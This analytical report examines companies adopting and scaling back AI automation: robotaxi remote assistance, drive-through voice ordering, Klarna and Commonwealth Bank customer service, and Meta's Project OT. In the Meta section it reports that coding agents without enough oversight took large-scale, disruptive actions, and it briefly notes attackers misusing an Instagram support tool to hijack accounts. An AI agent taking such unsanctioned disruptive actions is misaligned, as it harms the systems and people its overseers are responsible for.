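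The 1.5 workers per vehicle must include many people who were not remote assistants. Keeping one remote assistant on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week. At one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, that comes to 0.21 to 0.28 employees per car, less than a fifth of the reported 1.5. The others presumably did jobs such as cleaning, charging and recovering cars.

That hidden workload is substantial, but it doesn't prove that Cruise needed more labor than an ordinary taxi company. A conventional taxi running day and night would also need 4.2 drivers, plus people to clean and repair it. Cruise's cars didn't all run those hours, so this comparison favors Cruise. The company's larger problem was the cost of the engineers and equipment needed to develop the service.

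The interventions also have little to do with the accident. Frequent requests for help cost money, but a car that requests help has detected a possible problem. On 2 October the car misjudged the collision and acted before anyone could correct it. In the cost condition, the remote sessions belong under *r* and the dragging under *e*, and a low intervention rate does not guarantee a low rate of unnoticed failures.

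### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo also relies on remote staff and has continued to grow. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Those cars provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each ride required an average of less than two minutes of paid remote work, including time spent waiting.

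Waymo's ratio is two to three times better than the one Cruise gave in 2023. The comparison is rough, because some cars in each fleet may be parked or charging, and Waymo had more than two extra years to improve its software. Both ratios leave out cleaners, mechanics and other staff.

Nobody outside the self-driving companies can compare how often their vehicles need help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose the frequency, according to his office's March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The truck company Aurora wrote only that it "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo wrote, in a letter published alongside Aurora's, that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen. Both claims are plausible, but without the number of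 requests they don't show how much help the cars still need.

The seven companies Markey wrote to all use remote assistance and were still operating, so relying on human help does not always lead to withdrawal. But these companies alone cannot show whether heavier reliance makes withdrawal more likely, because any that had already failed for that reason would be missing from the group. Cruise does not supply the missing evidence, because the DMV's grounds for suspending it did not include remote assistance.

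Waymo's safety record is a more likely reason it has kept its permission to operate. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That is about 25 times the mileage Cruise had when it reported its first pedestrian injury, so the evidence is much stronger. But a good average does not rule out a failure like Cruise's. Like Cruise's cars, Waymo's are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, and whether that is safe depends on whether they have correctly located everyone nearby.

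Remote assistants can also introduce mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo says its software can reject an assistant's advice, and every company told Markey that its system would ignore dangerous suggestions. Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or the assistant's unfamiliarity with American road rules might have contributed to the school bus violation, but offered no evidence for either. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and the company requires them to hold a local driver's license rather than an American one.

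Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). New rules could raise Waymo's costs, for example by requiring it to employ only assistants with American licenses.

Waymo has kept expanding so far. In October 2026 it was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service across five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). The company had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of a $5 billion debt raise (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It reportedly wanted 8,000 by the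 end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). At February's staffing ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 remote assistants on duty at a time, though Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile as the software improves.

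## Automated order-taking at drive-throughs

When a drive-through gets an order wrong, the restaurant usually just has to remake a burger, and an employee can take over within seconds. Fast-food chains can therefore experiment with software that takes spoken orders with little risk, and they have reached different conclusions about it. McDonald's removed one system from more than 100 restaurants in 2024 and is now testing another. Taco Bell publicly reconsidered its system in 2025, then expanded it.

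### How the software takes an order

The software turns the customer's speech into text, despite engine noise, passengers and other cars. It then matches the text to the menu, including sizes, sides and changes such as "no onions". It confirms the order aloud or on a screen, then sends it to the restaurant's till so the kitchen can start cooking.

Errors can occur at every step of taking an order. In ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*, unnamed sources describe trouble with accents and dialects, and customers' videos show the system picking up orders from nearby cars. Software can also hear an order correctly but enter it incorrectly. One customer asked for chili as the side in a combo meal, but the software kept the default fries and charged for the chili as an extra, according to Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study*, for which paid "mystery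 shoppers" posed as customers at 13 American chains.

Confirmation helps only if the customer notices the mistake. The shoppers got some form of confirmation on 85% of visits, but a screen showed the order on only 44%. Kitchen staff can also bag the wrong food after the software has taken the order correctly.

### The McDonald's test with IBM

McDonald's bought Apprente, an AI company, in 2019 to speed up order-taking, and began working with IBM in October 2021. Their test of automated order-taking reached more than 100 US restaurants, out of 27,000 McDonald's drive-throughs worldwide. In June 2024 McDonald's told franchisees that it would switch the system off by 26 July.

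By then the system was famous for its mistakes. CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders* describes videos of two of them. In one, a customer wanted a hash brown, a sweet tea and a Coke, but the software added nine sweet teas and she abandoned the order. In the other, a customer asked for water and vanilla ice cream and got butter and ketchup as well. The videos show the kinds of mistakes the system made, but not how often it made them.

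McDonald's declined to discuss the system's accuracy. The main public figure comes from the brokerage BTIG, which put it in the low 80% range in 2022, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM*. McDonald's wanted at least 95% before expanding. IBM called the technology fast and accurate, and the system may have improved in the two years after BTIG's report. Morris (2024) notes in *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* that it is also unclear whether the system made service faster.

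Poor accuracy was probably the deciding cause, but the choice of supplier may have mattered too. McDonald's had signed a broad technology partnership with Google in December 2023, and when it ended the IBM test, it said voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future. The case therefore resembles both an expired pilot and a change of supplier. It still counts as a withdrawal, because the software had served real customers for more than two years and McDonald's didn't start testing its successor in restaurants until 2026.

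### What an accuracy figure means

An accuracy figure can refer to single items or to whole orders, and the difference is large. Suppose the software gets each item right 95% of the time and errors are independent. The chance that a five-item order is completely right is then

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Almost one customer in four would have something wrong with their order. The same calculation for other cases gives these shares of completely correct orders:

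| Accuracy per item | Three items | Five items | Ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The software would need to be about 99% accurate per item to get 95% of five-item orders completely right. Custom requests make this harder, since a burger with no onions and extra cheese gives the software three chances to make a mistake.

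BTIG's 82% figure could describe a fairly good system or a terrible one, depending on whether it counts orders or items. If 82% of five-item orders were right, the software was getting about 96% of items right. If 82% of items were right, only 37% of five-item orders were completely right.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a loud engine can spoil a whole order. If software were perfect on 90% of visits but got each item right only half the time on the noisiest 10%, it would still be 95% accurate per item, but about 90% of five-item orders would be completely right. A restaurant that knows only the accuracy per item can't tell how many orders will be wrong.

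Mystery shoppers check the food they receive, so their accuracy figures include the kitchen's mistakes. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) found that 86% of orders on ordinary visits to McDonald's were correct. If the kitchen gets 91% of orders right (an invented figure), the order-takers must get about 95% right for the overall figure to be 86%. McDonald's target for voice ordering may therefore have been no higher than the accuracy its employees already achieved.

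### Presto's hidden order-takers

Accuracy figures also don't always show whether software or people took the orders. Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a product for drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company said the product eliminated human order-taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in January 2025 that this was false.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own software transcribed speech for remote workers, mainly in the Philippines and India. By design, the workers entered every order, and the software then read a confirmation to the customer. Amazon, by contrast, used people to review uncertain purchases. In June 2023, Presto began piloting a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

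Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In December 2023 it disclosed that the average for its own software was 85%. The first version handled no orders without human help, but at that rate a restaurant using it would have seen its own employees step in on only 15 of every 100 orders and might have assumed that the software handled the rest alone. The restaurant would then have put *r* in the cost condition at 15% instead of 100%, with Presto paying for the difference.

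Presto's executives knew that a high accuracy figure for its order-taking product mostly reflected the performance of remote workers. One wrote in January 2022 that accuracy was not a major concern with people involved and could reach 95% or more. A year later, another objected that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors while the AI was doing "NONE of the work".

The SEC also found that Presto had failed to disclose that the units at its largest customer ran on software from another company, Hi Auto. The agency ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine after considering the company's finances. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order covered statements to investors and did not forbid restaurants to use the product, so this was not a case of lost permission. A week before the order, Presto (2025) had announced the sale of its assets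 to an investor group that would continue the voice business as a private company.

### Taco Bell's second thoughts

Taco Bell had voice ordering in more than 100 restaurants by July 2024. Its owner, Yum Brands, said the software had improved accuracy, shortened waits and raised profits, according to *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024). By mid-2025 the software was in more than 500 restaurants and had taken two million orders, according to the United Nations University.

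Customers had also started playing tricks on the system. In the best-known video, a man orders 18,000 cups of water. Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) reports that the system processed such orders, but IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* reports that it passed the man to an employee almost immediately. If the second report is right, the system responded roughly as it should have. A second video is better evidence of a fault. According to Jalopnik's *18,000 Waters In One Order Causes Taco Bell To Pause AI Drive-Through*, the software took an order for a large Mountain Dew and then asked which drink the customer would like with it.

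Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the system sometimes let him down and sometimes surprised him. The company advised franchisees to monitor it closely and pair it with staff at busy times. Taco Bell was reassessing where and when to use the software but had not decided to remove it.

The advice about busy times makes sense, because a slow order delays everyone behind it. In Intouch Insight's 2025 study, visits were 85 seconds shorter on average when customers didn't have to repeat their order. If repetition causes that delay, one misheard order adds a combined eight and a half minutes to other customers' waits when six cars are behind it, and nothing when the lane is empty.

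Taco Bell went on to expand the system to more than 890 restaurants across 38 states by July 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). In October the supplier, Omilia, reported early signs of lower staff turnover at those restaurants, with sales on par or better (PYMNTS, 2026, *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less*). Omilia has a commercial interest in the result, but even a small improvement in retention could be valuable, because hotel and restaurant workers quit at a rate of 3.5% a month in August, the highest of any US industry.

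### Other chains in late 2026

Wendy's uses a system that runs on Google's large language model. In its first test, in Columbus, Ohio, service was 22 seconds faster than the regional average, according to Fortune (2024). *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering* (Betz, 2026) reports that Wendy's was still expanding voice ordering in October 2026. White Castle aimed to have SoundHound AI's software in more than 100 restaurants by the end of 2024, but that target doesn't show how many use it today.

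Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain, now takes 1.1 million orders a month with voice AI. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the number of orders needing an employee has halved since January. The software can follow a customer who switches from English to Spanish mid-order. The chain plans to have it at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027.

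McDonald's has also returned to voice ordering. In June 2026 it was testing Archy, an assistant it developed with Google, in five US restaurants, according to The Washington Times (2026). PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the US rollout is due to start in 2027. McDonald's says Archy is more than 90% accurate, which could still be below the 95% it wanted before expanding IBM's system. McDonald's may be measuring accuracy differently, or it may have decided to accept more mistakes.

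The expected labor saving could justify more mistakes. McDonald's finance chief said Archy could eventually save a typical restaurant at least 50 hours of work a week (Durbin, 2026, *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*). At an assumed $15 an hour, that would be worth at least $39,000 a year. But the company says it doesn't intend to cut staff, so the benefit depends on what employees do with the freed time. McDonald's is also installing scales to check orders before they leave the restaurant. These can catch an employee's mistake, such as forgetting the fries, but if they compare the bag with the recorded order, they won't show that Archy misheard the customer.

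Chick-fil-A has ruled out replacing its human order-takers because its chief executive considers the conversation part of the hospitality. Visits to its drive-throughs were the slowest in Intouch Insight's 2026 study, at just over seven minutes, yet 98% of shoppers were satisfied. Saving a few seconds would probably do little for the chain, since its customers already tolerate the wait.

### Whether newer models fixed the faults

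McDonald's began its IBM test before chains used large language models to take orders. Later systems seem to make fewer mistakes, but they still make some of the same ones.

In Intouch Insight's 2025 study, the software got 81% of orders right when it took them alone. Accuracy was 95% when it began an order and then transferred the customer to an employee, even though employees presumably got the harder orders. Only about 25 visits involved a transfer, so one more mistake would have lowered the 95% by about four points. Customization caused 62% of the incorrect AI orders.

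Accuracy at the AI locations rose from 82.5% in 2025 to 90.8% in 2026, slightly above the 89.3% average for the main study. The 2026 figure appears to cover all 120 visits to those locations, including 28 in which employees took the whole order. Even if employees got all 28 right, accuracy on the other 92 visits would have been 88%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the human-only visits. Some of it could still be chance, because the samples are small.

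Comprehension has improved less clearly. In 2025, shoppers at the AI locations had to repeat their order on 34% of visits, compared with 22% in the main study. In 2026, nearly three in ten still had to repeat part of their order.

The software also still needs employees to help with some orders. It finished 77 of the 92 orders it handled in 2026, or 84%. QSR Magazine, cited by PYMNTS, reports that at the same three chains AI completed only 40% of orders without an employee. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of an intervention, so neither is a good basis for comparing suppliers.

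Even a consistent definition can miss remote workers. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* reports that employees intervened in 3% of AI orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's in another 2025 study by Intouch Insight. The article presents this as a success for Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles, but with about 40 visits per chain, 3% is a single order. The SEC also found that when Presto licensed Hi Auto's system in 2021, Presto's executives understood it to have some support from human agents. Hi Auto may have stopped using them since, but a shopper at the speaker probably wouldn't notice whether human agents were helping.

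Some recent failures come from software that speaks fluently but doesn't accept corrections. *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes an order that Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurants, phoned in to a pizzeria. He wanted one pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese, but the AI assistant kept treating the order as two pizzas, however often he corrected it. He had no easy way to reach a person, so he went to the restaurant, where employees blamed a bug that they later fixed. At a drive-through, an employee with a headset could have corrected the order before he reached the window.

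## Customer service agents at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

At a drive-through, an employee is already there to take over from the software, but a company that automates a call center has to decide in advance how many people to keep for the cases the software can't finish. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest bank, both got that number wrong.

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both kept their AI systems and changed their staffing plans, although news reports often say they replaced people with AI, regretted it and removed the AI. Neither case is a withdrawal, but both show how a company can overestimate the labor that a working system saves.

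### Klarna's assistant and the hiring pause

In February 2024, the buy-now-pay-later company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time agents, matched them on customer satisfaction and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. Customers finished in less than two minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

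Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant that year and was less impressed. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that it didn't make things up, but it recited help documents and soon passed him to a person, so he called it a filter in front of customer support. In his test, at least, it was closer to a chatbot than to an LLM agent.

Klarna had also stopped hiring. Its workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year, and Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, hoped to reach 2,000, largely thanks to AI, according to Finextra. In its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Klarna (2025) put the total decline at about 47% and said it came from people leaving, not from layoffs, but CX Dive (2025) reports that Klarna did lay off workers. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how many customer service jobs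 the assistant replaced.

### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organizing customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

The change was small. Klarna was testing what he called an "Uber type of setup", in which freelance agents choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Ivanova reports that it had two such agents at the time. A spokesperson told her that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing employees who left. Information Age later wrote that Klarna had rehired some of the staff it had replaced with chatbots, but the pilot Ivanova describes recruited new freelancers.

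It is hard to tell how much quality had fallen. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna said in early 2025 that customer satisfaction had not dropped, and later that the assistant's scores were on par with those of human agents. Both accounts can be true. If the assistant answers the simple questions and people get the difficult ones, equal scores don't show that the assistant would do as well as people on the difficult ones.

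Klarna's other evidence was old. In May 2025 a spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had reduced repeat issues by 25%. All three figures match those Klarna announced after the first month, when it reported the 82% improvement as a fall from 11 minutes to two.

By November 2025, Klarna was saying that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Leggett wondered how much the company had shaped its savings figures to suit its stock market listing that September. Klarna had a motive to present the savings from AI as large, but it kept investing in the assistant after the listing, which suggests that it believed the assistant was beneficial.

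### Klarna in late 2026

Klarna has not announced that it is withdrawing the assistant since then, and its latest public estimate seems to be 853 agents. In February 2026 its chief executive expected the white-collar workforce to shrink by a third by 2030, according to a headline on Fortune's *Klarna* page. In November Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) introduced a separate product, a personal assistant that shops for people through WhatsApp and iMessage.

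Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose from $44 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Klarna, 2025). This doesn't disprove the claimed $60 million saving, which is relative to what Klarna would have spent without the assistant. If the saving is $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter, the third-quarter cost in 2025 would otherwise have been about $68 million.

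The savings may since have leveled off. In Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), the adjusted cost of customer service and operations rose 18% in a year, to $57 million. The value of purchases also rose 18%, while the number of active consumers rose 8%. If the assistant were taking over a growing share of the work, this cost would probably have grown more slowly than the business. The evidence is weak because the category includes more than customer service, and newer products such as the Klarna Card may lead each customer to ask more questions.

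### What "work equal to 853 agents" measures

A company can estimate how many agents an assistant is equivalent to as

$$N = \frac{C \cdot t}{W}$$

where *C* is the number of cases the assistant handles in a month, *t* is the time a person would have taken over each one, and *W* is the time one full-time agent works in a month. *N* is therefore an amount of work, not a count of people who left.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents depends heavily on how the company calculated it. Dividing the 2.3 million conversations in its launch figures by 700 gives almost 3,300 per agent, so an agent working 160 hours a month would have to finish one every three minutes. At the old resolution time of 11 minutes, the same conversations would have required about 2,600 agents. Klarna may have allowed for agents handling several chats at once, treated part of the 11 minutes as waiting, or counted only conversations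 that the assistant finished alone. The figure of 700 isn't obviously inflated, but outsiders can't interpret it without knowing the method.

The estimate also leaves out some costs and can count work that nobody would otherwise have done. An assistant that replies instantly at midnight may attract questions that customers would have answered themselves. A conversation may also count as a completed case when the customer gives up after a useless answer. And *N* doesn't include the time staff spend on customers the assistant passes to them.

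A rise in *N* doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant has improved, either. *N* rose 22%, from 700 to 853, while CX Dive reports that Klarna's active users grew by 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The same assistant could have reached 853 just by serving more customers.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank declared 45 customer service roles redundant after introducing a voice bot to triage incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

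The union's members disagreed, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank had repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes.

Commonwealth Bank claimed that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. Some reports reverse this claim and say that calls rose by 2,000 a week. The union said that calls rose but did not say by how much.

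The bank and the union could both have been right, with the bot taking some calls away from staff while the number left for them to answer still rose. As an invented example, suppose the bank receives 50,000 calls a week and the bot removes 2,000. If customers also start making 5,000 more calls, staff will have 53,000 to answer, which is 3,000 more than before.

Even if the bank's figure is right, a drop of 2,000 calls a week doesn't justify cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls a week per person, or nine a day. At ten minutes per call, nine people working 38-hour weeks could answer them all, though the bank would need a few more to allow for breaks and quiet periods. The bank may have had other reasons to think it could spare the remaining roles.

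In August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologized and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The bank did not explain in its statement what it had overlooked. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months.

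The union credits its campaign for the reversal. The pressure probably mattered, since the bank gave way while the dispute was still before the Commission. But the bank was already paying overtime and having team leaders answer calls, so it also had a practical reason to keep the staff.

There is no sign that the bank removed the bot. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, described it as still triaging calls on the day the reversal became public. The plan was also much smaller than Klarna's. It involved 45 roles, less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact center staff.

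### Why the remaining cases take longer

Leggett told CX Dive that AI will fully automate simple inquiries and leave the nuanced ones to people. The cases that reach human agents will therefore take longer on average, so a manager who plans staffing from the number of cases and the average time per case before automation will keep too few people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a call center receives 900 cases a day. Of these, 700 are easy and take an agent five minutes each, while 200 are hard and take 20 minutes each. Each agent has 375 minutes a day for cases. A machine then takes over 600 of the easy cases, two-thirds of the total.

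| | Before the machine | After the machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reaching people | 900 | 300 | −67% |
| Average time per case | 8.3 minutes | 15 minutes | +80% |
| Total time needed | 7,500 minutes | 4,500 minutes | −40% |
| Agents needed | 20 | 12 | −40% |

A manager who cuts staff by two-thirds keeps seven agents. They can finish about 175 of the 300 cases, leaving 125 for the next day, when another 300 arrive. The manager will soon need agents to work overtime or team leaders to answer phones.

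Based on the old average time per case, the machine does the work of 13 agents. But it took over easy cases, and based on the time people would have spent on those, the same caseload is the work of eight.

Even 12 agents would be too few in practice, because they would have to be busy every minute and calls don't arrive evenly. Some customers will also have to repeat to a person what they already told the machine. If that adds a minute to each of the 300 cases, the center will need most of another agent's time. A 10% rise in demand across all kinds of case would require more than one extra agent.

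In the cost condition, the manager has underestimated *h*, the cost of helping with each case that still needs a person. This can ruin a staffing plan even if the machine is still worth buying. If an agent's time costs $0.50 a minute, the machine saves $1,500 a day instead of the $2,500 the manager expected. If the machine costs $1,000 a day, its net benefit is $500 a day instead of $1,500, and removing it would lose that $500. This best explains why both companies kept their systems.

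The evidence for this change in the mix of cases is stronger for Klarna than for Commonwealth Bank. Orosz found that Klarna's assistant passed questions it couldn't answer to human agents, and Leggett described the same division of work. Commonwealth Bank's staff complained of more calls, not longer ones, so a bad forecast of demand alone could explain the bank's mistake. A bot that sorts calls and handles the simple ones would make that mistake worse, but the bank has not published the length of its calls before and after it introduced the bot.

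The two companies also discovered the problem at different stages. Commonwealth Bank reversed its plan within weeks, while it could still offer the 45 employees their own jobs. Meta similarly did not have to replace anyone when it cancelled layoffs in 2026. Klarna, however, had gone without normal hiring for well over a year. Leggett said it had lost customer service staff with institutional knowledge, which new freelancers would take time to acquire. Losing experienced staff matters more after automation because the remaining cases need the most experience.

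### Call center employment since 2023

Employment figures give little support to the idea that companies are generally going back to human agents. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, but in no earlier quarter since 2009.

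The fall began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Timing alone is weak evidence that chatbots caused it, but Revelio Labs also compared call centers with other white-collar work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two grew together before ChatGPT, but afterwards it stalled or fell in call centers while it kept growing in other white-collar work. A general economic slowdown would not explain that difference, although better apps and websites, which also reduce calls, might explain part of it.

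American figures are consistent with this. The United States had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023. The latest official figure quoted by Contact Center Pipeline (2026) is 2,753,000, a fall of 3.7%. The magazine also puts annual staff turnover at 30% to 45%, so a call center that stopped replacing people could lose about a third of its staff in a year without layoffs. The much smaller national decline suggests that most employers are still replacing most of the people who leave.

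However, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call center employment is still growing quickly. In the Philippines it nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of that period came before the global peak, so the doubling doesn't show how fast the industry has grown since. The Philippines could also gain jobs while the global total falls, if companies move work there from richer countries.

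A 5.3% global fall in customer service employment is small compared with the two-thirds of chats that Klarna said its software handled. Many companies have automated less than Klarna, and demand for customer service may have grown. The change in the mix of cases would also make employment fall more slowly than the number of cases people handle. But if reversals like these two had been typical, employment should have begun to recover by now. Instead, Revelio Labs found that the most recent quarter had the steepest fall so far.

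## AI agents inside Meta and Amazon in 2026

The agents that Meta and Amazon used could change code, data or user accounts as well as answer questions, so some of their errors took effect before anyone had checked them. Both companies had serious incidents involving AI tools but kept most of the tools. The clearest case of removal was an Instagram support tool, which Meta switched off after attackers used it to take over accounts.

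### Project OT

In January 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior executives drew up a reorganization called Project OT (Organization Transformation). Katie Paul of Reuters revealed the details that August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of "talent-dense" staff would supervise it. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with waves of layoffs in May and November.

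The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a plan to replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". Meta had already tried a version of the plan with five pods, which built prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following six-month plans. TechSpot reports that at least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

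Meta confirmed the 60% figure to Reuters but said it came from scenarios for certain teams, and that it had never intended to cut 60% of its workforce. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that several major units were excluded and that the scenarios always allowed for moving people to other jobs instead of laying them off. In a statement quoted by Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, Meta said "it was never assumed" that it would adopt every scenario. Even so, one human resources executive projected cuts at least as big as the roughly 25% Meta made three years earlier.

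On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a later round in November. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, and that week it moved another 7,000 into AI roles. Leaders had not yet decided how many people to lay off in November, so the number of jobs saved by the cancellation is unknown.

Meta kept its coding agents, so this was a reversed staffing plan, like Klarna's, and not a withdrawal.

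### More code, few more features

Reuters obtained internal figures on what Meta was getting from its AI agents. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, posted the first two in June, and the others also come from internal posts. Meta declined to comment on the figures. The last column compares each measure's growth with the growth in features.

| Measure | Change in a year | Amount per feature, compared with a year earlier |
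|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | 2.35 times |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% | – |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | 1.03 times |
| Staff time spent on those incidents | +70% | 1.25 times |

Incidents grew much more slowly than code changes and only slightly faster than features. The increase in staff time is more worrying, because it means the average incident took about 21% more work to resolve. These comparisons are rough because the figures may cover different periods, and some of the new internal code may lead to features later.

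The 36% increase in features disappointed Meta because Project OT needed far more. A team that loses 60% of its members must produce 2.5 times as much per person to maintain its output. If agents caused the whole 36% increase and staffing stayed the same, Meta could have cut its teams by about 26% without shipping fewer features than a year earlier. That estimate ignores the extra time spent on incidents. By this measure, the agents were useful but didn't raise output enough for the most drastic scenarios.

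### What the agents caused and what the cuts may have caused

Some of the problems came before the layoffs of 20 May, so the layoffs can't have caused them. In March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" as AI-generated code increased. In April, according to an internal post, agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The April post is the most direct evidence against the agents because it describes what they did, not just a rise in incidents while Meta was using them.

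Staff losses may explain more of what happened later. Gergely Orosz, the technology writer who tested Klarna's assistant, argues in *The Pulse* that Meta damaged its own engineering organization. He reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labeling for AI training around the same time as the layoffs. Some teams he spoke to had lost key engineers who understood their systems. TechSpot similarly reports that headcount in some engineering units had fallen by up to 30% by the end of May.

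Losing people who know a system would make each incident slower to fix, which fits the 21% increase. Small pods could have the same effect. Orosz says a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding to alerts, needs at least six people, and a pod has at most five. But agents could also have slowed fixes by making larger changes or writing code that nobody on the team had read closely.

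The two causes can also make each other worse. If a unit's code changes grew by 220% while it lost 30% of its engineers, each remaining engineer would have about 4.6 times as many changes to understand and check, compared with 3.2 times if the unit had kept all its engineers.

To separate the causes, Meta would need to record whether an agent made the change behind each incident, then compare teams that lost engineers with teams that did not. It has not published such a comparison. The agents probably contributed to the early incidents, and the loss of experienced staff probably made the later ones harder to resolve.

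### Why Meta cancelled the second wave

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Employees were in open revolt, the agents were falling short of expectations, and some investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI.

Zuckerberg's later comments support the second explanation. At a town hall in July, he said agent development had not accelerated as Meta had expected over "at least the last four months", according to Pixel Envy's *Meta Laid Off Staff in Favour of Agentic Coding*, which quotes Reuters. Four months before July is March, so he could have known about the slow progress when he made his decision. Bosworth's post about code and features came afterwards, but executives may have seen similar figures earlier.

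Meta's concessions suggest that the employees' anger mattered too. They had objected to software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents, because many thought they were training their own replacements. In an internal survey, the share of employees with a favorable view of the company fell from 74% to 55%. After the layoffs, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needed to give staff more stability and that he didn't expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026. In a June memo, he admitted that the company had made mistakes in reshaping its workforce, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mistakes' in AI Workforce Shift* (2026). Meta also paused the tracking and let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

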